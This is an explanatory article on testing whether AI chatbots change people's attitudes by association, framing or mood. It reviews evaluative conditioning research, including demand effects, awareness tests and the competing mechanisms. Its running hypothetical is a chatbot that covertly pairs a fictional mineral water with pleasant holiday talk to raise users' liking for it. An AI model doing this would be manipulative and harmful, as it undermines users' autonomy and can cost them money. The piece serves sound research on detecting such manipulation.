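# Measuring whether AI systems shift attitudes by association, framing and feeling instead of argument

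## What influence without argument is, and what a test of it must show

An *attitude* is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as fondness for a brand of tea or distaste for a politician. People base some attitudes on reasons they could state. Others come from what a thing is paired with, how it is described, or people's mood when they encounter it. *Associative influence* is attitude change through pairing, framing or feeling, without any stated reason.

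*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from Google DeepMind, gives three reasons to treat conversational AI systems as a separate risk. A chatbot can adjust its output to the user's replies in real time. Over a long conversation, its influence can build up in small steps that users sometimes cannot notice. And no human reviews most of these conversations, whereas anyone can watch a television advertisement and complain about it.

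### A running example

Suppose a company offers a free chatbot for everyday chores. A user asks it to shorten an email, convert a recipe to metric units and draw up a packing list. The replies are competent, but they keep naming Brennick, a fictional mineral water. The email ends with a line about a week by the sea and a cold Brennick. The recipe comes with a remark about long lunches on a terrace with olives, bread and Brennick. The chatbot never mentions the water's taste, price or mineral content, and gives no reason to buy it. Three weeks later, the user likes Brennick rather more than before.

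Brennick is the *target*, the initially neutral thing whose evaluation is meant to change (psychologists call it the "conditioned stimulus"). The cheerful holiday talk is the *valenced partner*, the liked or disliked thing that appears with the target (the "unconditioned stimulus"). *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning* (De Houwer, 2007) gives the everyday example of Coca-Cola's "have-a-Coke-and-a-smile" advertisements, in which the brand name is the target and the smiling people are the partner.

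*Evaluative conditioning* is a change in how much someone likes one thing because it appeared together with something they already liked or disliked. De Houwer points out that researchers use the term for the procedure of showing two things together, for the resulting change in liking, and for a supposed mental process that links the two in memory. He recommends using it for the change in liking. By that definition, the Brennick chatbot carries out a procedure, and evaluative conditioning occurs only if the pairing changes liking. The definition doesn't specify which mental process is responsible, and theories of conditioning disagree about this.

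De Houwer's own Coca-Cola example does not pass this test. When an advertisement raises liking for a brand, he notes, it is hard to know whether the happy faces or the repetition of the name caused the change, so "evaluative conditioning" is only a hypothesis about the cause. *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a survey in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, still counts the relevance of these effects to everyday life among the field's most important open questions.

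### Pairing, framing, affect and their neighbours

Repetition is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out, at least in a laboratory. People can come to like a thing just because they have met it often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. A fair comparison for the Brennick chatbot is therefore a second chatbot that names the water equally often and in the same places, but beside talk of printer settings. Better still, each user could meet two invented waters, one beside holidays and the other beside printers, with the pairings swapped for half the users. De Houwer requires that the two targets differ only in what they are paired with, so they must also appear equally often.

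*Framing* means presenting the same matter with different emphasis or wording, so that people judge it differently. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Equivalence frames express one fact in logically equal ways, such as "two-thirds of voters support the policy" and "one-third oppose it". Emphasis frames pick out different aspects of an issue. For example, a speaker can describe homelessness in terms of children's right to safe housing or the cost of emergency shelters. A chatbot could report that nine in ten hotel guests finished their Brennick, or that one in ten left it. It could also discuss bottled water in terms of family picnics and leave out plastic waste.

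Equivalence frames look like a pure case of influence without reasons, since both versions contain the same fact. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, dispute this. Their examples are standard ones. People accept a medical treatment more readily when they hear of an 80% survival rate than of a 20% mortality rate, and they prefer beef that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat". But speakers do not choose their words at random. If a speaker is more likely to use frame A when some relevant condition C holds, then hearing A should raise the listener's estimate of C:

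P("A" | C) > P("A" | not-C) implies P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

A hypothetical example shows how much a speaker's choice of wording can reveal. Suppose a patient thinks it equally likely that the surgeon does or does not favour an operation. Surgeons who favour it speak of survival 80% of the time and otherwise of mortality, while the rest speak of survival 40% of the time. On hearing "survival", the patient should put the chance that the surgeon is in favour at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. On hearing "mortality", the patient should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. A patient who leans towards the operation after hearing "survival" has picked up a clue about an expert's opinion, which is a reason of a sort. So an experiment in which two logically equal wordings produce different attitudes does not by itself rule out that people were responding to reasons. The inference holds only where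 the choice of wording tracks something relevant. A chatbot's wording may not, but users may draw the inference anyway.

*Affect* here means the mood of the whole exchange. A chatbot might be warm, funny and admiring for half an hour and mention Brennick water only once, in a flat sentence about groceries. It doesn't pair the water with a holiday or describe it in flattering words, but the user's good mood might still raise their next rating of it. A good mood should also raise the rating of a rival water that the chatbot never mentioned, whereas pairing should raise only Brennick's, so comparing the two ratings is a way to tell affect from pairing.

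Feeling can also affect attitudes through the reasons people are given. In the theoretical paper *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) propose that a chatbot's memory, persona and interpersonal tone change how much weight users give to its statements. On this account, warmth needs a statement to amplify. Emotion also does not always push people towards agreement. El-Sayed and colleagues cite findings that anger sometimes makes people argue back, while guilt makes them more compliant.

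Selective but true evidence is harder to classify. If the chatbot truthfully says that Brennick is low in sodium but omits that it costs twice as much as its rivals, it has made a one-sided case, but one the user can still check and reject. Such evidence shifts attitudes considerably. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group. Models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive, and tailoring answers to the person added little. A large shift in attitude after a conversation with an AI system is therefore poor evidence of influence by association, because facts are a more likely explanation until a test rules them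 out.

### Ratings, reaction times and effect sizes

The simplest way to detect a changed attitude is *self-report*, in which people state their own evaluation by answering a question such as "How much do you like Brennick, from 0 to 100?" Its weakness is that users may guess what the researcher hopes to find, or may prefer not to admit that talk of beaches persuaded them to buy a bottle of water.

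With an *implicit measure*, researchers infer the evaluation from speed, errors or indirect judgements. A Brennick label might flash on a screen just before the user has to sort a word such as "sunshine" or "cancer" as good or bad. If the label speeds up responses to good words and slows responses to bad ones, the researcher infers a favourable attitude. The method works whether or not people know their own attitude, and Gawronski (2019) observes that claims that people are unaware of their attitudes often rest on that fact. This is weak evidence, because people may be well aware of an attitude that the method can detect without their help.

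Researchers compare studies with different scales by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is a *standard deviation effect* (SD). If users of the holiday chatbot rate Brennick at 56 on average, users of the printer chatbot rate it at 50, and the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect is 6 / 20, or 0.3 SD. A difference of 0.45 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 is the same size.

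### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Google DeepMind's researchers distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues treat both as forms of persuasion, which people can, at least in theory, resist, unlike coercion. Rationally persuasive outputs are likely to shape behaviour, beliefs or preferences by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs are likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

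This draws on two philosophical accounts of manipulation, which differ on whether the person must be unaware of it. Daniel Susser, who is also a co-author of the DeepMind paper, holds with Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum that manipulation is hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, holds that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards proper to them, as when a belief is false or an emotion does not suit the situation. If a user spots the Brennick trick and comes to like the water anyway, the influence is no longer manipulative on the first account, but it may well be on the second, provided that someone set out to produce a desire for the water that nothing about the water supports.

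The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the main objections to defining manipulation as hidden influence or as influence without reasons. The first definition seems too narrow, because nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet most people would count them as manipulation. The second seems too broad. Graphic pictures of the damage smoking does may tell a smoker nothing new, and a smart suit at a job interview is weak evidence about the wearer, but neither looks obviously manipulative. The encyclopedia adds that even accurate information can raise concerns about manipulation, since someone chose which facts to include. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a mechanism of AI persuasion, and concede that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame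 the client's body in the same session. A finding that attitudes shifted for some cause other than reasons is therefore relevant to a charge of manipulation but does not settle it.

The same paper distinguishes *process harm* from *outcome harm*. Manipulation does process harm because it damages a person's autonomy, even if nothing bad follows. Outcome harm is the harm that results from the influence, and honest argument can cause it too. For example, someone may persuade a carer, with good reasons, to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. If the Brennick chatbot is manipulative, it does process harm even to users whose liking never changes. It would do outcome harm only if something bad resulted, such as a user on a tight budget paying double for water.

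Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned this pair of harms into two measurements. They use *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative cues in its replies, as a proxy for process harm. They use *efficacy*, how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after interacting with the model, to measure outcome harm. They call this "persuasive efficacy" because a conversation can contain both sound arguments and manipulative cues. Their control group read one-sided information cards, so the comparison shows how much more a conversation changes beliefs or behaviour than slanted information does, but not how much of that difference came from something other than reasons.

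### What a test has to establish

To say that the chatbot shifted attitudes to Brennick by association is to make several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *The model's output caused the change.* Chance must decide which users get the holiday chatbot and which get a comparison version. Otherwise a hot summer, or an existing taste for mineral water, could explain the ratings.

2. *Pairing, framing or feeling did the work, and reasons did not.* The comparison version has to match the original in repetition and in information. Even that may not be enough, since users can build a reason out of a pairing: "people drink it at nice hotels, so it must be good". Researchers need to ask what users came to believe about the water as well as how much they like it.

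3. *The user noticed, or did not.* This claim is empty until the researcher says what there was to notice. A user might register that the name kept coming up, or have *pairing awareness*, which means knowing which target appeared with which kind of partner. Suspecting that someone is promoting the water is different again, and so is realising that one's own liking has changed. A "no" to one of these questions does not imply a "no" to the rest.

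4. *The change lasted.* A rating taken a minute after the last cheerful message may catch a passing mood. Users have to rate the water again days or weeks later, with no further mentions in between.

A randomised experiment with one rating at the end can establish the first claim. People often take such a result as support for the second and third claims too, assuming that an attitude that changed without an obvious argument must have changed without reasons and without the user noticing.

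People can notice an influence that offers no reasons and still be affected by it. A user may see that the chatbot brings up Brennick whenever it mentions the seaside, yet come to like the water slightly more. Laboratory work suggests that this is not unusual. *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning*, an eye-tracking study, cites several earlier experiments in which conditioning was stronger, or appeared only, when participants knew which target was paired with which partner.

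The reverse also happens. Suppose another user, on a low-salt diet, asks for a week of menus, and the chatbot correctly mentions in passing that Brennick contains little sodium, but not that three cheaper waters contain just as little. The user notices no steering and within a month has forgotten where the fact came from, but still buys Brennick because it is low in salt.

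## Laboratory experiments on pairing and the rival explanations

Psychologists have been running simpler versions of the Brennick experiment since the 1950s. In one of the earliest (Staats and Staats, 1958), participants thought they were learning two lists of words at once, one by eye and one by ear. Names of nationalities appeared on a screen, and about a second after each name the experimenter said a word aloud. Most of the spoken words were neutral, such as "chair" or "twelve", but either "Dutch" or "Swedish" was always followed by pleasant words such as "gift" and "happy", and the other by unpleasant ones such as "bitter" and "failure". Participants later rated the nationality paired with pleasant words as more pleasant than the other, although nobody had told them anything about Dutch or Swedish people. Jones, Olson and Fazio (2010) retell this experiment in *Evaluative Conditioning: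 The "How" Question* because psychologists still disagreed, half a century later, about how seeing two things together leads people to like one of them more.

### A standard experiment, step by step

Uram and Balas (2026), in *Shaping attitudes toward body-related cues via evaluative conditioning*, ran a typical pairing experiment online. They tested whether people come to like geometric figures more after seeing them beside certain photographs of human bodies, and analysed answers from 146 participants.

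Targets should start out neutral, so that liking can move in either direction. Uram and Balas used eight figures (circles, squares and triangles) and asked participants to rate each from −10 ("I dislike it very much") to +10 ("I like it very much"). No figure's average differed reliably from zero. Researchers should also check that participants like or dislike the stimuli paired with the targets as intended. In this study, those stimuli were eight photographs of bodies, and participants gave the average-weight bodies a mean liking of 4.01 and the obese bodies −4.37.

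The experimenter then decides which target goes with which partner. This should be randomized separately for each participant, or reversed for half of them. Otherwise, a figure that people like more just because they have seen it before could seem to have been conditioned by its partner. Uram and Balas appear to have shown every participant the same four figures beside obese bodies. That is a weakness, though probably a modest one, since participants liked the two sets of figures almost equally at the start.

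In the pairing phase, a figure and a photograph appeared side by side for 3.75 seconds. Each of the eight pairs appeared eight times in random order, for a total of 64 trials. Other laboratories show the target shortly before the partner, or give each target several partners that are all pleasant or all unpleasant. At the end, participants rate the targets again, this time without the partners.

The usual score is the average liking for targets with positive partners minus the average liking for targets with negative partners. If participants also rated the targets beforehand, researchers can compare the changes instead. These are the mean liking ratings from Uram and Balas's experiment:

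| Figures shown with | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| average-weight bodies | −0.05 | 0.88 | +0.93 |
| obese bodies | 0.02 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

The simple score is 0.88 − (−0.40), or 1.28 points. The difference between the two changes is 0.93 − (−0.42), or 1.35 points. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the effect is roughly 0.4 SD.

The subtraction cancels out the effect of mere exposure, since participants saw both sets of figures equally often. But a single score doesn't show whether the change came from a rise or a fall. In this experiment the rise was statistically reliable, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance. Sperlich notes in a dissertation that conditioning experiments offer hardly any evidence that negative partners work better than positive ones, even though people tend to remember negative information better.

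### Participants who try to help

Participants in such an experiment may respond as they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Someone who has seen a triangle beside attractive people eight times, and is then asked how much they like the triangle, can easily guess which answer the experimenter is hoping for. Page (1969), in *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*, made this objection to the Staats and Staats method. He found that ratings were more closely related to participants' awareness of what the experimenter wanted than to their awareness of the pairings, and argued that the supposed conditioning was cooperation with the experimenter.

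One common safeguard is to present the rating as separate from the pairing. In a 1970 experiment described by Jones and colleagues, Zanna, Kiesler and Pilkonis gave participants electric shocks, supposedly to test some physiological instruments. One word, such as "light", signalled the start of each shock, and another, such as "dark", signalled its end. During a rest break, a second experimenter asked participants to fill in a survey on the meanings of words, as though for a different study. Participants rated the word for the start of the shock less favourably than a control group did, and the word for its end more favourably. Researchers also use cover stories and implicit measures, or ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about and repeat the analysis without those who guessed its purpose. This last check works only if participants are able and willing to say what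 they suspected.

Nudler, Zvi and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Demand Characteristics Do Not Play a Dominant Role*, tested the objection directly. In three experiments they told participants the research hypothesis, sometimes reversing it to say that things shown with pleasant partners would become less likeable. This changed what participants believed the researchers expected but hardly changed the conditioning effect. Even participants who thought the researchers expected the reverse preferred the targets shown with pleasant partners. However, participants generally found the usual hypothesis more plausible, so the instructions did not fully reverse their expectations.

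The dispute over demand effects continues. In a conference talk, *Recent evidence dismissing the role of demand characteristics in evaluative conditioning effects*, Corneille calls the new evidence anything from "unimpressive to entirely nonsensical". He points out that researchers originally dismissed demand effects because they believed they had shown conditioning without awareness, and that later work has cast doubt on those findings. Still, Nudler's results are hard to reconcile with plain obedience, because obedient participants should have reversed their ratings when the stated hypothesis was reversed.

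A subtler kind of demand effect could survive that test. In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush (2023) distinguish participants' awareness of the hypothesis, their motivation to go along with it and the strategy they use to do so. They stress that the resulting experience can be genuine. For example, a cooperative participant might dwell on the pleasant things paired with the triangle until she likes it. Her rating would then be honest and her attitude would have changed, but perhaps only because she was in an experiment. Someone using a chatbot to convert a recipe has no motive to go along with a hypothesis.

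### How large the effect is, and what changes it

Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 SD (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58). On the 100-point Brennick scale, with a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be a difference of about 10 points. They estimated that about 70% of the variation between studies came from real differences in the effect and the rest from sampling error. Because the effect differs between studies, the average does not describe any single procedure or predict what a chatbot would do.

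Hofmann and colleagues identified some sources of this variation. Effects were larger when people were highly aware of the pairings, when they could consciously see the partner, and when attitudes were measured by self-report rather than implicitly. Effects were also larger straight after the pairings than after participants had encountered the target several more times without its partner.

The average of 0.52 SD may also make the effect look more reliable than it is. In the same year, Jones and colleagues called the effect "seemingly ephemeral" in their own laboratories. They quoted a 2005 paper by De Houwer, Baeyens and Field, who knew of many published and unpublished failures to find the effect and concluded that evaluative conditioning was "certainly not a robust research finding". Including the unpublished failures would lower the pooled average.

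Studies disagree on whether more pairings produce more liking. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) cite a 1992 experiment in which the effect grew with the number of pairings and levelled off after about 20. Kurdi and Banaji, in *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements*, which had 5,317 participants across the whole project, varied the number from 4 to 24 and found no difference on an implicit measure. The earlier experiment used self-report, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither result supports assuming that a chatbot that mentions Brennick forty times has ten times the effect of one that mentions it four times.

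Existing attitudes about things that matter to people seem harder to change. Uram and Balas review attempts to improve people's satisfaction with their bodies by pairing photographs of those bodies with smiling faces. Early studies of women with body concerns looked promising. But a randomised trial with adolescents who had eating disorders found no specific benefit over a placebo, and neither did a well-powered repeat of the original procedure with female students. A mobile phone game did no better than its control version, and a version that replaced the smiles with Facebook "likes" and emojis also failed. Uram and Balas suggest that their geometric figures may have worked because nobody had a personal stake in them. If so, pairing should change opinions of an invented mineral water more easily than a voter's opinion of a well-known party.

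Most of these experiments measure only ratings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Dislike Chocolate*, also measured behaviour. They randomly assigned 102 female students to two groups. One group saw pictures of chocolate beside unpleasant photographs and pictures of fruit beside pleasant ones, in 100 pairings of two seconds each. The comparison group saw the same foods equally often, but each food appeared equally often with pleasant and unpleasant photographs. Afterwards each student rated the pictures, took an implicit test and spent eight minutes with 120 small wrapped chocolates, supposedly to judge their taste.

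The effect was smaller on measures further removed from the pictures. The conditioned group's preference for chocolate over fruit was 1.28 SD lower than the comparison group's on self-report and 0.48 SD lower on the implicit measure. Both scores compare the two foods, so greater liking for fruit may account for part of the gap. When the students tasted real chocolate, the conditioned group judged it 0.41 SD less favourably. They ate 33.6 grams on average, against 37.7 in the comparison group, a difference of less than one five-gram piece that could easily be due to chance. The amounts varied widely from student to student, so this is not good evidence that pairing leaves eating unchanged. A rough confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 14 grams less to 6 grams more.

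Five students guessed that the pictures were meant to influence them, and excluding these students did not change the pattern of results. But the largest effect appeared on the measure where students could most easily give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is that the mind links any two things that are active in it at the same moment. Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2018) defend a version of this idea in *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*. If a triangle keeps appearing beside a smiling face, a link forms between them, and seeing the triangle later activates the face and the good feeling that goes with it. The link does not record how the two things are related or depend on what the person believes. Aspirin, for example, might become linked to headaches because people often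 think of the two together, even though they know that aspirin relieves headaches.

In Gawronski and Bodenhausen's model, people learn *propositions*, such as "aspirin reduces headaches", as well as associations, and can learn both at once. They therefore accept that a change in liking after pairing does not by itself show which kind of learning caused it.

De Houwer, Van Dessel and Moran (2020), in *Attitudes beyond associations*, argue that propositions alone can explain how pairing changes liking. A proposition specifies how things are related and can be true or false. "John loves Mary" and "John is an adversary of Mary" describe different relations, though either would explain why people often see the two together. On this view, pairing changes liking only after someone has formed a proposition about the pairing, which can be as simple as "this triangle appears with nice pictures". The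 person may then infer that the triangle is nice too, because things that occur together often have the same value.

This need not involve careful thought. De Houwer and colleagues allow that propositions can come back to mind automatically, and that people can draw irrational conclusions from them. They also concede that a theory about the form in which the mind stores an attitude is difficult, if not impossible, to prove or refute. Experiments can more easily test what information affects an attitude.

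Jones, Olson and Fazio favour a third mechanism for many cases, which they call implicit misattribution. The partner arouses a feeling, and the person mistakes it for a reaction to the target. If so, pairing should work best when it is hard to tell where the feeling came from, for instance when target and partner appear together and the feeling is mild. A person might mistake the mild pleasure of seeing a garden for a reaction to the triangle shown beside it, but would be less likely to attribute the distress of an electric shock to the triangle.

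Jones and colleagues do not offer this as the only mechanism. In the 1970 shock experiment, participants knew which word came before the shock, so they could learn to treat it as a warning. Hearing the word "gift" after "Dutch" has no comparable consequences. They conclude that two procedures can both produce evaluative conditioning and have little else in common.

### When the drug prevents the illness

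The explanations predict different results when the pairing and its meaning should have opposite effects on attitudes. Suppose people see a drug's name beside a picture of a disease, together with the statement that the drug prevents it. If only beliefs about the relation matter, they should like the drug more. A bare mental link between the drug and the disease should make them like it less, and so should disgust that they mistakenly attribute to the drug. This test therefore distinguishes the belief explanation from the other two but does little to distinguish those two from each other.

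*Does Co-Occurrence Information Influence Evaluations Beyond Relational Meaning?* (Béna, Mauclet and Corneille, 2022) reviews such experiments. In one from 2013, Moran and colleagues showed participants alien creatures that started or stopped either a pleasant melody or a human scream. When asked directly, participants preferred the creatures that stopped the scream to those that stopped the melody, which fits what the creatures did. On fast sorting tasks, the same people favoured the creatures that stopped the melody, as if only the sound paired with each creature had counted. Several later experiments did not find this effect of co-occurrence alone. Where it does appear, a lapse of memory could explain it without a separate kind of learning, since someone in a hurry might remember "creature" and "scream" but fail to retrieve "stopped".

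A different approach avoids comparing two tasks. Researchers show participants fictional medicines that cause or prevent good or bad health outcomes and ask whether each medicine is positive or negative. They then fit a simple model to the answers. With probability R, the answer follows the stated relation. Failing that, it follows the value of the partner with probability C. Failing both, the participant guesses "positive" with probability B. The chance of a positive answer is then:

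causes a good outcome: R + (1 − R)C + (1 − R)(1 − C)B

prevents a bad outcome: R + (1 − R)(1 − C)B

"Positive" is the correct answer for both medicines, so the difference in how often people give it, (1 − R)C, shows the effect of the pairing itself. With invented values of R = 0.6, C = 0.2 and B = 0.5, people would answer "positive" 84% of the time for the medicine that causes a good outcome and 76% for the one that prevents a bad outcome. If the pairing had no effect of its own, C would be zero and both figures would be 80%.

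Most of the studies that Béna and colleagues cite found that both R and C were above zero, though one found only weak evidence for C. The method has a flaw similar to the memory problem above, because some of the answers that raise C may come from people who misread or forgot the word "prevents".

Béna and colleagues tried to get around this by measuring ambivalence. Someone with both a good and a bad reaction to a medicine should report mixed feelings, and their mouse cursor should waver between the answers "positive" and "negative". This also let them look only at answers that fitted the stated relation. They ran four preregistered experiments, the first two with medicines that caused or prevented health conditions and the last two with made-up names that "loved" or "loathed" pleasant or unpleasant animals. In all four, participants reported more mixed feelings when pairing and meaning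 conflicted, although the evidence from the first was weak. Cursor movements showed the same conflict in the three experiments where participants saw the pairings, but not in the fourth, where they only received a description of them. A later paper, *An Assimilative Effect of Stimulus Co-Occurrence on Evaluation Despite Contrasting Relational Information* (2025), also reports that people's evaluations of an item move towards whatever it was paired with when the stated relation points the other way, an effect it calls "potentially ubiquitous".

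Other experiments show how much the relation matters, even on implicit measures. Kurdi and Banaji told some participants that the pairings they were about to see were informative about the true nature of the targets, and told others that they were not. This changed how much participants learned from the pairings. They had earlier found that merely telling people about upcoming pairings shifted implicit attitudes more than showing them the pairings, and that showing the pairings as well added nothing. In *Implicit Evaluations Reflect Causal Information*, Kurdi, Morris and Cushman had 1,082 participants watch a machine that dispensed rewards. Some stimuli activated the machine and others were merely present when the reward came, and implicit evaluations reflected this difference. Relations other than opposition can also matter. *When People Co-occur with Good or Bad Events* reports that it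 makes a difference whether someone causes good outcomes or merely predicts them.

These results count against the idea that the mind only records which things appear together. What people believe about a pairing changes its effect, often decisively. In many experiments, but not all, the pairing alone still seems to have a smaller effect. Gawronski and Bodenhausen can treat this effect as the link they predicted. Supporters of De Houwer's account can reply that people stored the right proposition but retrieved only part of it.

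### Pairing can transfer more than liking

In *attribute conditioning*, a target takes on a specific quality of its partner, such as being athletic, and not just its pleasantness or unpleasantness. *A Model of Attribute Conditioning* (Unkelbach and Förderer, 2018) describes a 1996 study in which participants saw a pizza box beside a racing car. They rated the brand higher for fast delivery than people who had not consistently seen the two together. Pictures of kittens similarly made a brand of tissues seem softer.

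These two results could instead reflect a *halo effect*, the tendency to credit things we like with other good qualities, because participants also liked the brands more. Förderer and Unkelbach therefore paired men's faces with athletic and unathletic people whom other raters had found equally likeable. The faces came to seem more or less athletic, while liking for them barely changed. In a later experiment, they used celebrities with two well-known qualities, such as Angelina Jolie, whom people saw as both attractive and devoted to her family. Before the pairings, they brought one of the celebrity's two qualities to participants' minds. Only that quality carried over to the target, whereas a halo effect should have raised both.

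They also tested whether the target acquires a lasting quality of its own or depends on a continuing link to its partner. After pairing faces with drawings of athletic and unathletic people, they showed participants that the athletic people had grown fat and the unathletic ones muscular. The original effect on the faces disappeared or even reversed. Participants had apparently linked each face to a particular person, so their view of the face changed when that person did. If the pairing had simply transferred a feeling to the face, the later change should not have affected it. But the result concerns athleticism, and Gawronski and Bodenhausen expect liking to behave this way mainly when a target is repeatedly paired with the same partner. When the partners vary, the target may become linked to the good feeling itself, and later news about any one partner should then make no difference.

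Pairing does not transfer every property. Uram and Balas asked participants to estimate the width and height of the figures in the study, and pairing a figure with larger bodies did not make it look larger.

Attribute conditioning makes it harder to tell from users' stated reasons whether an AI persuaded them by argument. If a chatbot keeps mentioning Brennick beside marathon runners and mountain air, a user may later say that she likes the water because it is healthy. Her reason may be sincere, but the chatbot never said anything about health. An experimenter who relied on her explanation would wrongly conclude that an argument had persuaded her.

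### Pairing as weak evidence

The same difficulty arises with liking. If De Houwer and colleagues are right, the user of the holiday chatbot has noticed, at some level, that Brennick appears alongside good things and has concluded that it is probably good. This resembles the inference from a speaker's choice of words that Sher and McKenzie describe. If the user gives Brennick an even chance of being a good water, and expects a chatbot to put a good water beside a holiday scene 60% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, one such mention should raise her estimate to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

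Further mentions should add less than the formula suggests because they are not independent evidence. They all come from the same chatbot, and perhaps from a single instruction by its owner. Once the user has spotted the pattern, she learns little from another mention. This may be one reason Kurdi and Banaji found no difference between 4 pairings and 24, although they did not test that explanation.

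Whether such an inference counts as a reason depends on how strictly "reason" is defined. The user could state the belief, question it and give it up, and it might be sound if good hotels choose good water. But if the maker of Brennick paid for the mentions, the pairing carries no information about the water, and the facts do not support her conclusion. She might also never have put the inference into words. Her attitude still changed by associative influence, as the term is used here, because the chatbot stated no reason, but this does not mean that no reasoning took place.

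A difference in liking between users of the holiday chatbot and users of the printer chatbot would show that the pairing mattered, but not whether it worked through association, misattributed feeling or information. Gawronski and Bodenhausen, who use a stricter criterion, would count it as evidence of association if the partner's value still affected people's attitude to the target after they had rejected what the pairing seemed to imply. An experimenter could truthfully tell some users of the holiday chatbot that a random-number generator had chosen which brand would appear beside the beaches. If those users liked Brennick no better than the printer group did, the uninformed users had probably been treating the placement as information. If they liked it just as much as the uninformed users did, association or misattribution would become more likely, provided that they had believed the experimenter.

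## Whether pairing works on people who do not notice it

If pairing changes liking only through what people conclude from it, it should not work on people who never notice it. It could still work on them if the mind links things automatically or attaches a feeling to the wrong object. Psychologists have therefore spent decades trying to condition people without their knowledge.

A user of the Brennick chatbot could be unaware in several ways. She may never notice that the chatbot keeps mentioning the water alongside holidays. She may notice but forget by the time a researcher asks. Or she may remember but not realise that it made her like the water more. Most experiments ask people afterwards which things appeared together. This tests their memory, but researchers have often treated the answers as evidence of what people noticed at the time.

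### The surveillance task

In *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning*, Olson and Fazio (2001) told participants that the study was about surveillance and vigilance. Participants watched for particular items among several hundred words and images shown in random order. Among the other items, one unfamiliar cartoon character repeatedly appeared with pleasant words and images, and another with unpleasant ones. In a surprise rating task afterwards, participants preferred the character paired with pleasant items. In a second experiment, the preference also appeared on an implicit measure. Yet when participants were asked to estimate which items had appeared together, they showed no memory of the pairings.

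Few published studies used the task afterwards, and most of those were small. In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2020), including Olson, repeated the experiment with 1,478 adults in many laboratories, after registering their plans in advance. The result depended on the rule for excluding participants judged aware of the pairings. The remaining participants showed a small effect under the original rule but none under three other rules.

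Kurdi and others, including several members of the replication team, reanalysed these data in *Unaware attitude formation in the surveillance task* (2022). They concluded that the awareness questions were neither reliable nor valid enough for the purpose. They also calculated Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. None of the four rules gave convincing evidence of an effect without awareness, and under three of them the evidence favoured no effect. Participants who seemed fully unaware showed no reliable effect. When they combined the awareness measures into a stricter rule, the estimated effect was close to zero.

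### How a noisy awareness test creates a false effect

Suppose that 1,000 users each see two invented brands of water, one paired with holidays and the other with printers. Afterwards, 600 know which brand was paired with which, and they rate the holiday brand 10 points higher. The other 400 do not know, and they rate both brands equally. Pairing would then have no effect on unaware users.

The researcher asks everyone which water appeared beside holidays, and counts those who answer wrongly as unaware. If one in five of the 600 users who knew about the pairing answers wrongly, and half of the 400 others guess wrong, the "unaware" group has 120 + 200 = 320 members. If the 120 who knew prefer the holiday water by 10 points, the group prefers it by 120 × 10 / 320, or 3.75 points, with all of that preference coming from people who knew about the pairing.

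A second, independent question reduces the error. Only 24 knowledgeable users would get both questions wrong, along with 100 of the others, so the false effect falls to 24 × 10 / 124, or about 1.9 points. A real effect on unaware users would level off above zero as the test improved. In the surveillance data, the effect almost disappeared under the stricter rule.

Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, shows that the problem arises whenever awareness and the effect are imperfectly correlated. He simulated 200 participants, each with an awareness score and a performance score, such as how much faster they respond to something they have learned. The correlation between the two was 0.28. The average performance score was 101, and among participants whose awareness score was zero or below it was still 64. The cause is regression to the mean. If researchers express both scores as distances from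 their averages, in standard deviations, then:

expected performance score = correlation × awareness score

Someone 1.3 SD below average on awareness should be only 0.28 × 1.3, or about 0.36 SD, below average on performance. If the average effect is well above zero, this person will probably show an effect too.

Tests with small samples can also easily miss awareness that exists. Shanks describes a meta-analysis of 67 experiments on learning in visual search, none of which had found reliable awareness of what participants had learned. When pooled, the same experiments showed clear awareness, at 0.16 SD. On average, each test had about a one in five chance of detecting it.

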